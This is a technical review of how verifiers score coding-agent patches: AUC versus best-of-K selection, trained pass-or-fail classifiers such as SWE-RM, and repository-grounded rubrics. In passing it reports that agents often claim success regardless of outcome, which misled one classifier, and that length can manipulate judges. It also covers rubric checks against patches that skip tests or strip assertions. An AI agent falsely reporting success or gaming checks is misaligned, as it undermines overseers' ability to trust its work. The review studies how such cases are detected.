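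A verifier that reads the finished patch has more evidence to use. Iyengar analysed the verifier from R2E-Gym, a project that released both a coding agent and a model to score its patches, on 22 attempts at each of 492 Verified tasks. Its AUC was 0.79 pooled and 0.75 within tasks. The verifier scores easy tasks higher (a task's average score has a correlation of 0.59 with its solve rate), but it keeps most of its ability to rank patches when comparing attempts at the same task. This result covers only one verifier and one fairly weak agent. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested behaviour-based predictors on 17 models and found a within-task AUC of 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest, so a good AUC on a weak agent may not hold for a stronger one.

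Most published AUCs for patch verifiers are pooled across tasks. Best-of-K selection always compares patches for the same task, so when a study reports both, the best-of-K results are a partial check on how well the verifier ranks patches within a task.

| Study | AUC | Patches compared | Selection (random choice in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shum and colleagues | 0.783 | Pooled, one agent, 500 tasks | 62.0%, best of 32 (51.6%) |
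| Zeng and colleagues | 0.810 | Pooled, several agents | – |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | 0.886 | Pooled, one agent | 40.6%, best of 16 (22.6%) |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | 0.62 | Pooled, two agents | 73.8%, best of 8, mixed tasks only (57.9%) |
| Iyengar | 0.79 and 0.75 | Pooled and within tasks, one agent | – |

The AUCs in different rows are not comparable, because the same verifier's AUC can vary widely depending on the patches it scores. The R2E-Gym verifier scored 0.79 in Iyengar's analysis but 0.643 on Zeng and colleagues' test set, which mixes patches from several models and two kinds of agent software. The DeepSWE verifier scored 0.667 on that set and between 0.732 and 0.758 on Shum and colleagues' trajectories.

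### What an acceptance is worth

Developers often turn the score into a decision by accepting every patch above a threshold. How far they can trust an acceptance depends on how many patches were good to begin with. Suppose a verifier accepts a share τ of passing patches and a share f of failing ones, and a share p of all patches pass. The share of accepted patches that pass, called the precision, is

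τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

The share of accepted patches that are good depends on how many patches pass the tests, even when the verifier is equally accurate. Suppose a verifier accepts 80 percent of good patches and 20 percent of bad ones. If half the patches in the test set pass, as in Zeng and colleagues', 80 percent of those it accepts are good. If 30 percent pass, that share falls to 63 percent (0.24 / 0.38), and if 5 percent pass, it falls to 17 percent (0.04 / 0.23).

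Sampling more patches doesn't remove this limit. Iyengar shows that if a developer samples K patches for a task and submits a random one of those the verifier accepts, the chance of success is the verifier's precision multiplied by the chance that it accepts at least one patch. In the 30 percent case, four patches give a 54 percent chance, and no number of patches gives more than 63 percent. A single patch gives 24 percent, which is worse than submitting it unchecked, because the verifier sometimes rejects a good patch and the developer has no other to submit. Filtering single attempts this way with the R2E-Gym verifier, at a threshold of 0.5, lowered the resolve rate from 32.5 to 25.1 percent.

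The calculation treats τ and f as fixed, but they change with the task. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 verifier models and found that they accept a larger share of correct answers on easier problems, while the share of wrong answers they reject follows no clear trend. If that holds for patches, an accepted patch on a hard task is even less likely to be correct than the formula suggests. The rates also change with the agent. Iyengar compared two Llama models on mathematics problems, using 19 reward models as verifiers. With 16 of them, the stronger Llama model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often. The difference disappeared when the threshold was reset for each Llama model so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed. A developer who switches to a better agent therefore has to measure the verifier's rates again.

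A high pass rate among the patches can also inflate a verifier's score. Wang, Chen and colleagues report F1, which combines precision with the share of good patches accepted. One of their verifiers has an F1 of 0.81 on SWE-bench, although it is worse than random choice at selecting patches. It accepts 99 percent of good patches, and 69 percent of the patches it accepts are good. In a set where 69 percent of patches pass, accepting every patch would give an F1 of 0.82.

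### Which measure to use, and how far to trust it

A verifier used for selection is best measured by best-of-K, at the K the developer intends to use and with both reference points. Within-task AUC is a useful addition because it uses every pair of passing and failing candidates, not only the winner. It should not replace best-of-K, though, because a few failing candidates with top scores can ruin selection while hardly affecting AUC.

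A verifier that filters training data should be judged by its precision among the patches it keeps, measured at the pass rate of the real pool rather than on a balanced test set. Recognizing easy tasks raises this precision, because patches for easy tasks are more often right, but it also skews the data toward those tasks. In the two-task example, a threshold of 0.5 would keep all ten patches for the easy task and none for the hard one, with a precision of 90 percent. Zeng and colleagues ranked their trajectories regardless of task, so their filter could have had this effect. Counting the remaining tasks at each level of difficulty would show whether it did.

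Within-task AUC is the most important measure when a verifier supplies the reward. Zeng and colleagues' training method rewards each attempt relative to the others at the same task, so shifting or stretching all the scores for a task doesn't change the rewards. The verifier in the two-task example would give every attempt the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing, despite the verifier's pooled AUC of 0.90. Calibration matters more when the training method uses the raw score or adds it to a test verdict. Best-of-K performance alone is not enough, since Shum and colleagues found that two verifiers that selected about equally well gave very different results in training.

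On 500 tasks, the sampling error in these figures is larger than many of the differences that studies report. The standard error of a resolve rate p measured on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 60 percent on 500 tasks this is 2.2 points, so the 95 percent margin is about 4.3 points either way. Two verifiers tested on the same patches can be compared more precisely, because only the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails affect the difference between them. If there are 60 such tasks and they split 35 to 25, the better verifier leads by 2 points, with a margin of about 3. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports a lead of 1.4 points, or seven tasks, over always submitting Claude Opus 4.5's patch, and a lead that small could easily be chance.

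AUC is no more exact. With 250 passing and 250 failing patches, an AUC of 0.81 has a margin of error of about 0.04 by a standard approximation. Dockerless's lead of 0.143 over the DeepSWE verifier is well beyond that margin, but its lead of 0.051 over GPT-5.4 is only slightly larger than it. Within-task AUC uses only tasks that have both passing and failing attempts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had 142 such tasks in one analysis, with ten attempts at each, and could not reliably distinguish an AUC below about 0.55 from chance.

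The agent's randomness adds to the uncertainty when a study trains an agent with a verifier and then runs it once on the benchmark. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two kinds of agent software. The same agent's resolve rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. They recommend several independent runs per task, particularly when the expected improvement is small.

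## Training a model to predict pass or fail

A pass-or-fail classifier can score a new attempt without a rubric, a reference patch or access to the repository, but training one requires many attempts that have already been tested. Most published classifiers for coding agents are trained the same way, and differ mainly in the number of training attempts, the agents that produced them, and the longest trajectory the classifier can process.

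### The recipe

Developers start by collecting trajectories. Shum and colleagues ran three models (Qwen3-Coder-Max, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) on issues from four public datasets, using two kinds of agent software and allowing up to 100 steps per attempt. This gave them more than 400,000 trajectories, which they labelled by running tests once on each patch. They then discarded incomplete attempts, attempts with bad tool calls and every issue that no attempt had solved, which left about 100,000 trajectories.

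Each trajectory becomes one long prompt. It contains the agent's instructions, every turn of the attempt and the patch, and it ends by asking whether the assistant resolved the request, YES or NO. The label supplies the right answer, and fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more likely. If y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the loss on one example is

−[ y log P(YES) + (1 − y) log P(NO) ].

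Suppose the model cannot tell apart the trajectories in some group, and 70 percent of them pass. The average loss over the group is lowest when P(YES) is 0.7 and P(NO) is 0.3. Training therefore pushes P(YES) toward the pass rate among trajectories the model cannot tell apart.

To score a new attempt, the developer enters the same prompt without the answer and reads off the probabilities of the two words. The score is

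r = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, which excludes any probability the model puts on other words. If the model gives YES 0.60 and NO 0.20, the score is 0.75. These scores can rank ten attempts even if the model's printed answer would be YES for all of them.

The alternative is to attach a new output layer that produces a number. *SWE-Lego* (2026) found little difference between the two designs with a few attempts per task, but the YES/NO version kept improving with more attempts while the numerical one levelled off. With 16 attempts by an agent of 8 billion parameters, the YES/NO version resolved 49.6 percent of tasks, 2.8 percentage points more than the numerical one.

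### From school mathematics to SWE-RM

The approach comes from work on school mathematics. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems, labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. At test time, the second model scored 100 new solutions to each problem, and the highest-scoring one was submitted. This improved results about as much as making the model that wrote the solutions 30 times larger.

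They also ran into problems that later appeared with software. With little training data, the verifier did not help, because it memorized answers before learning to recognize good reasoning. Selection improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then got worse, because the larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Some solutions reached the right answer by faulty reasoning and were wrongly labeled correct, as happens when a bad patch passes weak tests.

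Labels take far more work to produce for software. For *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) spent about 200 hours of human work on environments for 2,438 issues from 11 repositories. They trained their verifier on only 2,636 trajectories, half passing and half failing. Some came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest from the agent whose patches the verifier would rank. That agent resolved 20.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt and 32.0 percent when the verifier selected among 16 attempts. A perfect selector would have reached 42.8 percent, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible gain.

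When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned all of the model's weights and used it to select among eight attempts, 27.2 percent of tasks were resolved. When they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the figure rose to 29.8 percent. They suggest that LoRA kept the model from overfitting to the small number of training examples.

The R2E-Gym verifier was trained on 3,321 trajectories, all by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) used a classifier trained in the same way on R2E-Gym's issues, but it accepted trajectories of up to 76,000 tokens instead of 32,000. The DeepSWE agent resolved 42.2 percent of tasks with one attempt. Using the classifier and generated tests together to choose among 16 attempts raised this to 59.0 percent, while a perfect selector would have reached 71.0 percent.

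Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM, a much larger verifier based on the same idea, on about 100,000 trajectories from some 170 repositories. It has a context window of 256,000 tokens, and it uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Training took about 20 hours on four servers with H100 chips, so the main expense was collecting and testing the trajectories.

### Which training choices matter

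Before training the final model, Shum and colleagues varied one factor at a time and tested each version on 32 attempts at every SWE-bench Verified task.

The amount of training data made the clearest difference. Verifiers trained on more than 20,000 examples generally selected patches better as the number of attempts, K, grew. With fewer than 5,000 examples, selection could get worse, because each added attempt is another chance for a wrong patch to get an unusually high score. Selection improved until about 25,000 examples, then only slightly up to 100,000. Calibration also improved greatly between 500 and 100,000 examples. About 25,000 examples may be enough for a developer who only wants to choose among finished patches.

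They also varied the ratio of passing to failing examples while keeping the total fixed:

| Passing : failing | Best of 32, Flash | Best of 32, Max | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 62.0% | 71.0% | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 60.8% | 70.2% | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 61.0% | 69.4% | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 61.6% | 71.8% | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 |
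| 1:8 | 60.2% | 70.6% | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 |

The verifier scored attempts by two Qwen3-Coder models, Flash and Max. Shum and colleagues chose the 2:1 ratio, which gives the best AUC and calibration on both. The evidence from selection is weaker, because the results for each model span less than 2.5 points and the 1:4 ratio did best on Max.

Much of the effect on calibration probably has a simple cause. A classifier learns how common passes are in its training data, and its scores are off when passes are more or less common in use. If the odds of a pass are ρ_train in the training data and ρ_use among the patches it later scores, then

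learned odds = true odds × (ρ_train / ρ_use).

If an agent passes half the time, a classifier trained on one pass for every eight failures would give a patch with an even chance of passing odds of 1:8, or a score of 0.11. Max passes 67 percent of the time, which is about 2:1, so the classifier trained at 2:1 needed no correction on Max's attempts. This match can't fully explain the results, because 1:1 should then have been best for Flash, which passes 51.6 percent of the time. A developer who knows the pass rates of both the training data and the agent can correct the odds afterwards. The correction doesn't change how patches rank, so the training ratio matters less for selecting among them.

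Mixing trajectories from different agents helped somewhat. On Flash's attempts, a verifier trained on Flash's own trajectories had an AUC of 0.785, compared with 0.778 for one trained on Claude's and 0.804 for one trained on both. The mixture also had the lowest calibration error, 0.033 against 0.148 and 0.113. On Max's attempts, the mixture again had the best AUC but the worst selection result, 70.2 percent against 71.0 and 70.6, although a gap of four tasks out of 500 could easily be chance. Pan and colleagues found a larger benefit in their smaller dataset. The selection result stayed at around 22 percent when they trained only on trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude, and rose to about 27 percent when they added the agent's own attempts.

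The source of the issues mattered about as much as the choice of agents. Selecting solutions with a verifier trained only on SWE-rebench, a collection of real GitHub issues, resolved 61.2 percent of tasks on Flash and 71.8 percent on Max, compared with 58.4 and 70.0 percent when the verifier was trained on SWE-smith's artificial bugs. Combining SWE-rebench with SWE-smith and SWE-Gym gave the same selection results as SWE-rebench alone, but Shum and colleagues used the combination because it improved calibration and gave them more data.

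Context length, the amount of text the model can take in, had the largest effect on selection after data size. The attempts that the verifier selected resolved 66.8 percent of tasks with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 74.4 percent with a limit of 256,000. However, only 0.5 percent of trajectories fit within 16,000 tokens, so that verifier had almost nothing to score, and its result is about what Max achieves with a single attempt. At 32,000 tokens, the limit of the SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym verifiers, 12.5 percent of trajectories fit and the result was 67.4 percent. At 64,000, 88.3 percent fit and the result was 70.6 percent. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from being able to score long attempts at all. Only the last step, from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, is hard to explain this way, because it raised the result by 1.4 points while making room for just another 0.5 percent of trajectories.

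Reading many whole trajectories uses a lot of tokens. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *LatentSift* that scoring 16 DeepSWE attempts with the DeepSWE classifier takes about 827,000 tokens per task, nearly as many as the agent used to produce them.

### Selection results

Shum and colleagues had the final SWE-RM choose among 32 attempts per task. They compared it with two older classifiers and two test-based methods. Each test-based method has a model write new tests, runs them on every patch and chooses the patch that passes the most.

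| Verifier | How it scores | OpenHands-LM-32B | Flash | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | – | – | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | Generated tests | 42.4% | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE | Generated tests | 44.2% | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym | Classifier | 41.6% | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | Classifier | 44.6% | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | Classifier | 48.8% | 62.0% | 74.6% |

On Max, three of the four older methods did worse than submitting a single attempt. SWE-RM beat the best of the four by seven points, which is well beyond chance, but the comparison favours it in two ways. The SWE-Gym classifier's limit of 32,000 tokens is too short for most of these trajectories, and SWE-RM, unlike the older classifiers, had trained on attempts by Flash and Max at other tasks. Its lead over the best alternative shrinks to 4.2 points on OpenHands-LM-32B, which supplied none of its training data.

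An outside test on newer agents suggests that familiarity matters a good deal. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used SWE-RM to choose among eight attempts per task. On Nemotron 3 Ultra, its choices resolved 61.6 percent of tasks, compared with 58.6 percent for random choice and 76.2 percent for a perfect selector. On Qwen 3.6 27B, the corresponding figures were 67.6, 64.5 and 78.6 percent. SWE-RM therefore achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain over random choice on each. On Nemotron, it did slightly worse with eight attempts than with four.

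Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to the change of agent and agent software, since SWE-RM was trained mostly on Qwen3-Coder's attempts. They also found that two or more attempts tied for the top score on about 18 percent of tasks, which leaves the choice between them to chance. The drop may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because they were testing SWE-RM as a rival to their own method, and a verifier choosing among eight attempts has less room to improve results than one choosing among 32. Still, older classifiers also transfer poorly to new agents. *SWE-World* (2026) used the R2E-Gym classifier and one from OpenHands to choose among eight attempts by a new agent, which raised the share of tasks resolved from 55.0 percent with one attempt to only 59.4 and 59.6 percent. The classifier in *SWE-Lego* beat the same two on its own agent's attempts, despite being smaller than either. *SWE-Lego*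 suggests this is partly because the classifier's training data resembled that agent's behaviour.

A developer with a new agent should therefore expect to collect and test some of its trajectories before relying on an existing classifier. This reduces the effort that a classifier saves, but the tests can run on a few repositories with good test setups rather than on every repository where the agent will work.

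### What an AUC of 0.77 gets wrong

SWE-RM's AUC is 0.783 on Flash and 0.768 on Max. An AUC of 0.77 means that when a passing attempt is paired with a failing one, the failing attempt gets the higher score 23 percent of the time. A training group of eight attempts, four of which pass, contains 16 such pairs, and about four would be in the wrong order. The number could be higher, because these AUCs pool all 500 tasks and the score may partly reflect how easy a task is.

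The errors are more obvious when a developer uses the score to accept or reject patches. Suppose the scores of passing and failing attempts follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.77 then means that the centres of the curves are only about one standard deviation apart:

AUC = Φ(d / √2), so d ≈ 1.05,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the distance between the centres in standard deviations. A threshold halfway between them accepts 70 percent of passing patches and 30 percent of failing ones. If 30 percent of all patches pass, half of those accepted are wrong. A stricter threshold that lets through only 10 percent of failing patches accepts just 41 percent of passing ones, and more than a third of the accepted patches are still wrong.

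Selection tolerates more scoring error, because a passing attempt only has to score higher than the other attempts at the same task. With the same bell curves, if 16 of 32 attempts pass and the errors are independent, a passing attempt scores highest about nine times in ten. But the errors are probably not independent, because an agent that misreads an issue is likely to misread it the same way several times, and a classifier that gives the resulting patch a high score once will tend to do so each time.

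### Classifiers published since mid-2026

SWE-RM gives a one-word answer without first writing an analysis. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, trained a model of the same size to write one before it answers. They first trained it on 10,390 explanations in which GPT-5.5 compared a passing and a failing attempt at the same issue and identified what made the difference. They then used reinforcement learning on a larger set that had only test verdicts, with a reward of +1 when the model's answer matched the verdict and −1 when it did not.

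Before training, the model answered NO, predicting failure, for only 68 of the 43,445 test trajectories, and many of its other answers were unreadable. Its accuracy rose from 57 percent to 66 percent after it learned from the explanations, and to 78 percent after reinforcement learning. Because 66 percent of the test trajectories pass, answering YES every time would also have scored 66 percent. The finished model beat that baseline by 12 points, all gained through reinforcement learning. On the trajectories from R2E-Gym, its accuracy was 62 percent, below the 68 percent it would have scored by always answering YES.

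The finished model accepts 85 percent of passing attempts but rejects only 64 percent of failing ones. For a yes-or-no judge, these rates correspond to an AUC of 0.75, close to SWE-RM's on a different test set. All the trajectories came from one agent. The test issues were a random fifth of the dataset, so many probably came from repositories also used in training. Hu and Chong have not yet used the model for selection or compared it with other verifiers. The reinforcement learning took 533 hours on 128 chips, and it isn't clear that the written analysis justifies that much compute.

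While an agent works, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, that represent the text so far. Han and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the test verdict from these states, which avoids reading the trajectory a second time. They combined the classifier's score with a measure of whether an attempt's hidden states lie closer to those of past successes or past failures. The method requires access to the agent's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

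They used the combined score to discard half of the 16 DeepSWE attempts for each task, then ran tests and applied the usual classifier to the rest. On tasks with at least one passing attempt, this filter kept a passing attempt 97.7 percent of the time, compared with 97.4 percent for the DeepSWE classifier and 93.2 percent for discarding at random. The filter barely changed the share of tasks resolved after final selection (60.1 percent, compared with 59.3 percent without it), but it cut the cost of verification by 62 percent.

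Other recent work scores individual steps. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rate an agent's next action, using ratings by GPT-5.6 instead of test verdicts. This raised MiniMax-M2.7's score from 75.5 to 77.2 percent. When MiniMax-M2.7 instead chose among three of its own finished attempts, without special training, it scored 75.9 percent; always choosing the best attempt would have given 82.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 1.7 points by the same method, so a capable model can sometimes select usefully without special training, but not reliably.

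### Cues that are not evidence

A test verdict depends only on the patch, because the tests run on a clean copy of the repository, but the classifier learns the probability of a pass given the whole trajectory. Some of the trajectory is real evidence, such as the output of any tests the agent ran and the source files it opened. The classifier has no other way to see those files. Other features only tend to accompany success, but using them also lowers the training loss. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier worked well on math solutions from a much larger model, and they thought it might be relying on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking the reasoning.

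Length is the most obvious of these cues. Longer trajectories fail more often, according to earlier research that *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) reviews, probably because an agent that is stuck keeps going. Han and colleagues tested this cue by replacing their filter with a rule that keeps the eight attempts with the fewest steps. On DeepSWE's attempts, the final result was 58.4 percent with this rule and 59.3 percent with the trained classifier as the filter. On attempts by R2E-Gym's agent, it was 47.6 percent with the rule and 46.6 percent with R2E-Gym's own classifier. These results show that a trained model with billions of parameters can be little better than a step count at discarding the worse half of the attempts. Tests and a trained classifier still made the final choice in each case, so the results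 don't show that step counts could replace a classifier.

Trajectory length can also stop predicting failure as agents change. Together AI found that its agent took more steps per attempt as reinforcement learning went on, and learned to check edge cases and run the repository's existing tests. A classifier trained to associate long trajectories with failure would have scored these attempts lower for their length. Judges that read only source code can have the opposite bias, favoring longer output. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that length can be used to manipulate such judges on web-page tasks.

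Agents also tend to claim success whether or not they have succeeded. *R2E-Gym* (2025) found that its classifier paid most attention to such claims in one failed attempt that it wrongly approved. But selection got worse when the classifier was given only the patch, so the rest of the trajectory evidently also contains useful information.

When the training data comes from several agents, a classifier can learn to recognize the agent. If Claude's attempts pass more often than Flash's, it can learn to give Claude-like writing a higher score. Pan and colleagues limited this by taking as many failing as passing trajectories from each group of agents, so that an agent's group did not predict the result. A classifier can also learn to recognize whether an issue is hard or easy. The pairs that Hu and Chong used for their explanations address this because each issue contributed one success and one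 failure. Balancing only the total number of passes and failures does not remove either cue.

Neither kind of balancing removes differences in length or claims of success, which vary even between attempts by the same agent at the same issue. A developer could test whether these affect the model's scores by comparing attempts that end in identical patches. Unless the tests are unreliable, such attempts get the same verdict, so any difference between their scores is an error caused by the rest of the trajectory. The developer could then edit an agent's closing message to sound more or less confident, without changing the patch, to measure how much of that error comes from the agent's claims.

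## Writing a rubric for a patch and grading against it

Unlike a classifier, a rubric can work without training on test verdicts, and a developer can read its criteria to see where a patch lost points. Raghavendra and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published a method of this kind, called Agentic Rubrics, in January 2026. In this method, an agent explores the repository before writing the criteria.

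### From repository to score

The rubric writer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It has 30 turns to search files, read code and run commands. It may read the project's existing tests, but not the hidden tests, the reference patch or the version history. It is instructed to write criteria without solving the issue.

The criteria fall into four groups, called axes. The examples below come from the rubric for a Django bug. Django drops a model's default sort order when a database query groups its rows, but the query's `ordered` property still returned True.

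| Axis | Criteria per rubric | Example |
|---|---|---|
| File change | 4–8 | The patch adds a check to `QuerySet.ordered` |
| Fit with the issue | 3–6 | `ordered` still returns True after an explicit `order_by` |
| Integrity | 3–6 | The patch does not skip tests or remove their assertions |
| Runtime | 3–6 | `ordered` gives its answer without querying the database |

Each criterion has a weight of 3 (must-have), 2 (important) or 1 (nice to have). The writer's instructions require every criterion to cover a single point and to name exact files and functions, because the judge cannot see the repository. The judge is GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting. It receives the issue, the patch and the criteria, and gives each criterion a mark of 1 or 0. It does not read the trajectory, so an agent's claims of success cannot mislead it as they misled R2E-Gym's classifier. If w_i is the weight of criterion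 i and s_i its mark, the score is

S = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i.

The fix for the Django username bug has to change a pattern in each of two classes. A short rubric might require the first class to reject a trailing line break (weight 3), the second class to do the same (3), ordinary usernames to stay valid (2) and unrelated files to stay untouched (1). A patch that corrects only the first class fails the second criterion and scores (3 + 2 + 1) / 9, or 0.67. A patch that only adds a comment would still meet the last two criteria and score 0.33. Because the score is a weighted average, one fatal defect may lower the score only slightly.

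### Choosing among 16 patches

Raghavendra and colleagues compared rubrics with four other ways of choosing among the 16 patches that each of their two Qwen models wrote per task. Self-consistency picks the patch that most resembles the other 15. A direct judge, also GPT-5, reads the issue and the patch and scores how likely it is to be correct. The last two methods, like the rubric method, start with Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploring the repository. In one, Claude writes tests, which are run on every patch. In the other, it writes its own fix, and GPT-5 compares each patch with that fix.

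| Selection method | Qwen3-32B (%) | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Self-consistency | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Generated tests | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to a generated fix | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Direct judge | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Rubrics | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect selector | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The rubrics beat the direct judge, the best alternative, by 3.5 and 4.0 points, or about 18 and 20 tasks. If the two methods' choices had different outcomes on 80 tasks, the 95 percent margin on the difference would be about 3.5 points, so neither lead is conclusive on its own. Each lead lends the other some support, but both come from the same 500 tasks. The leads over generated tests, 7.0 and 5.2 points, are more convincing.

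None of these alternatives is a trained classifier. The direct judge is a general-purpose model that was not trained on test verdicts for patches, so the comparison does not show whether rubrics would outperform a verifier like SWE-RM.

On Qwen3-32B's patches, the rubric score has a pooled AUC of 0.886. Most passing patches score between 0.85 and 1, while failing patches' scores vary widely and are often around 0.4 or 0.5. Precision averaged over all thresholds is 0.722, compared with about 0.23 for random scores.

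### What the writer and the judge contribute

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the criteria from the issue alone, without access to the repository, selection performance fell by 4.0 points on Qwen3-32B's patches, to slightly below the direct judge's result. On Qwen3-Coder's patches it fell by 1.4 points, or seven tasks, which could be chance.

One pair of criteria shows why access to the repository might help. The issue was about how the documentation tool Sphinx displays keyboard keys on web pages. Without the repository, the model wrote that the patch should change the file containing the "HTML generation logic", but with it, the model named the class `KeyboardTransform` in `transforms.py`. A judge that sees only the patch can look for a class name, but has to guess whether an unfamiliar file contains the right logic. But a criterion that names one class also penalizes a good fix made elsewhere.

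The choice of model to write the rubric had a larger effect. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, rubrics by Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave results of about 54 percent. Rubrics by Qwen3-Coder itself and by Meta's Code World Model gave about 45 percent, and those by Qwen3-32B about 43, not far above random choice. Weaker models often failed to produce a usable rubric file. Qwen3-32B produced one for 74.6 percent of tasks, and on the rest every patch scored 0, so the rubric could not help. These failures explain little of the gap. If selection was random on the tasks without a usable rubric, and those tasks were no harder than the rest, Qwen3-32B's usable rubrics still gave only about 44 percent.

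*Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that better models do well because they write more criteria, though Gemini 3 Pro's short rubrics select patches as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5's longer ones. Claude averages more than 20 criteria, and Qwen3-32B about half as many. A list of 22 criteria can separate a patch that meets 18 from one that meets 15, while a list of five might score both the same.

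A later, larger study also casts doubt on this explanation. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, adapted the method at the software company Faros AI to measure the quality of patches as well as rank them. On 44 Sphinx tasks, they tried three rules for rubric length, which produced averages of 10.4, 12.3 and 22.8 criteria and within-task AUCs of 0.751, 0.754 and 0.754. What the criteria cover seems to matter more than how many there are, at least for small fixes like these.

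The choice of model to judge the patches matters less than the choice of model to write the rubric. Raghavendra and colleagues graded Qwen3-Coder's patches against rubrics written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and got 52.6 percent with GPT-5 mini as the judge, 54.2 percent with GPT-5 at low reasoning and 55.0 percent with GPT-5 at high reasoning. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the differences could be noise. A developer can therefore spend most of the budget on writing the rubric, which happens once per issue, and use a cheap model to grade the patches.

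### Training a small model to write rubrics

A smaller model can learn to write better rubrics from a stronger one. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 2,000 trajectories in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored a repository and wrote a rubric. For comparison, they also trained Qwen3-32B as a pass-or-fail classifier on 4,696 tested patches from 2,000 issues. Patches chosen using the fine-tuned model's rubrics were better than those chosen using the classifier or the original Qwen3-32B's rubrics. Fine-tuning on the rubric trajectories also reduced the number of failed submissions and made the rubrics' structure more like Claude's.

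The classifier was a fairly weak baseline. It was trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, and Shum and colleagues found that with training sets that small, selection can get worse as the number of attempts grows. It was also given only the patch, although R2E-Gym's classifier selected better when it had the trajectory as well. Regardless of this comparison, the rubric writer has the advantage that its training examples need no test verdicts, so a developer could collect them from repositories where no tests run.

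### A patch that stops a crash and loses the layout

Tests and rubrics give different results on a task from Matplotlib. Saving a figure with an inset, a small chart drawn inside a larger one, crashed when the user chose `bbox_inches="tight"`, which crops the margins. To work out the crop, Matplotlib calls a locator, the object that calculates where the inset goes. It doesn't pass the locator a renderer, the object that converts sizes into pixels. The locator then tries to get a renderer through its own `figure` attribute, which is empty, and the program stops with an error.

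Qwen3-32B's patch returns a box of zero width and height if the renderer is missing or if the next step raises either of two kinds of error. This stops the crash, and the patch passes all the hidden tests. But the cropping code now treats the inset as having no size, and according to Raghavendra and colleagues, the saved figure no longer has a correctly placed inset.

Several criteria in the rubric cover this fault by requiring that the inset keep its position and size, and that the fix work with tight cropping and with sizes in both inches and percentages. Others only prescribe a particular repair. Two file-change criteria require the patch to set `self.figure` on the locator before measuring the inset, and a runtime criterion restates this requirement. The patch does not do this, but neither does the released code in Matplotlib's *inset_locator.py*, which gets a renderer from the chart's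 figure and passes it on. The table compares both versions with the criteria.

| Criterion | Zero-size box | Matplotlib's released code |
|---|---|---|
| The inset keeps its position and size | Not met | Met |
| The fix works for sizes in inches and in percentages | Not met | Met |
| The fix works with tight cropping | Not met | Met |
| The patch sets `self.figure` first (three criteria) | Not met | Not met |

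The rubric has 22 criteria. Code written like Matplotlib's own would fail three of them and score 0.86 if all the criteria had the same weight. The instructions for writing the rubric forbid checking the same behaviour more than once, but this rubric does, which increases the penalty for a different repair.

The Django rubric has the same mixture. One agent's patch passed the tests by clearing the sort order whenever a query gained a computed column, even if the programmer had specified one. The criterion about an explicit `order_by` covers this mistake, but another criterion requires the changes to stay between lines 1218 and 1230 of one file.

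### When the tests pass and the rubric rejects

Raghavendra and colleagues audited 100 tasks to find out how often such rejections have merit. For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, they had GPT-5 at medium reasoning label each failed criterion as useful or not. GPT-5 could see the issue, the reference patch and the hidden tests.

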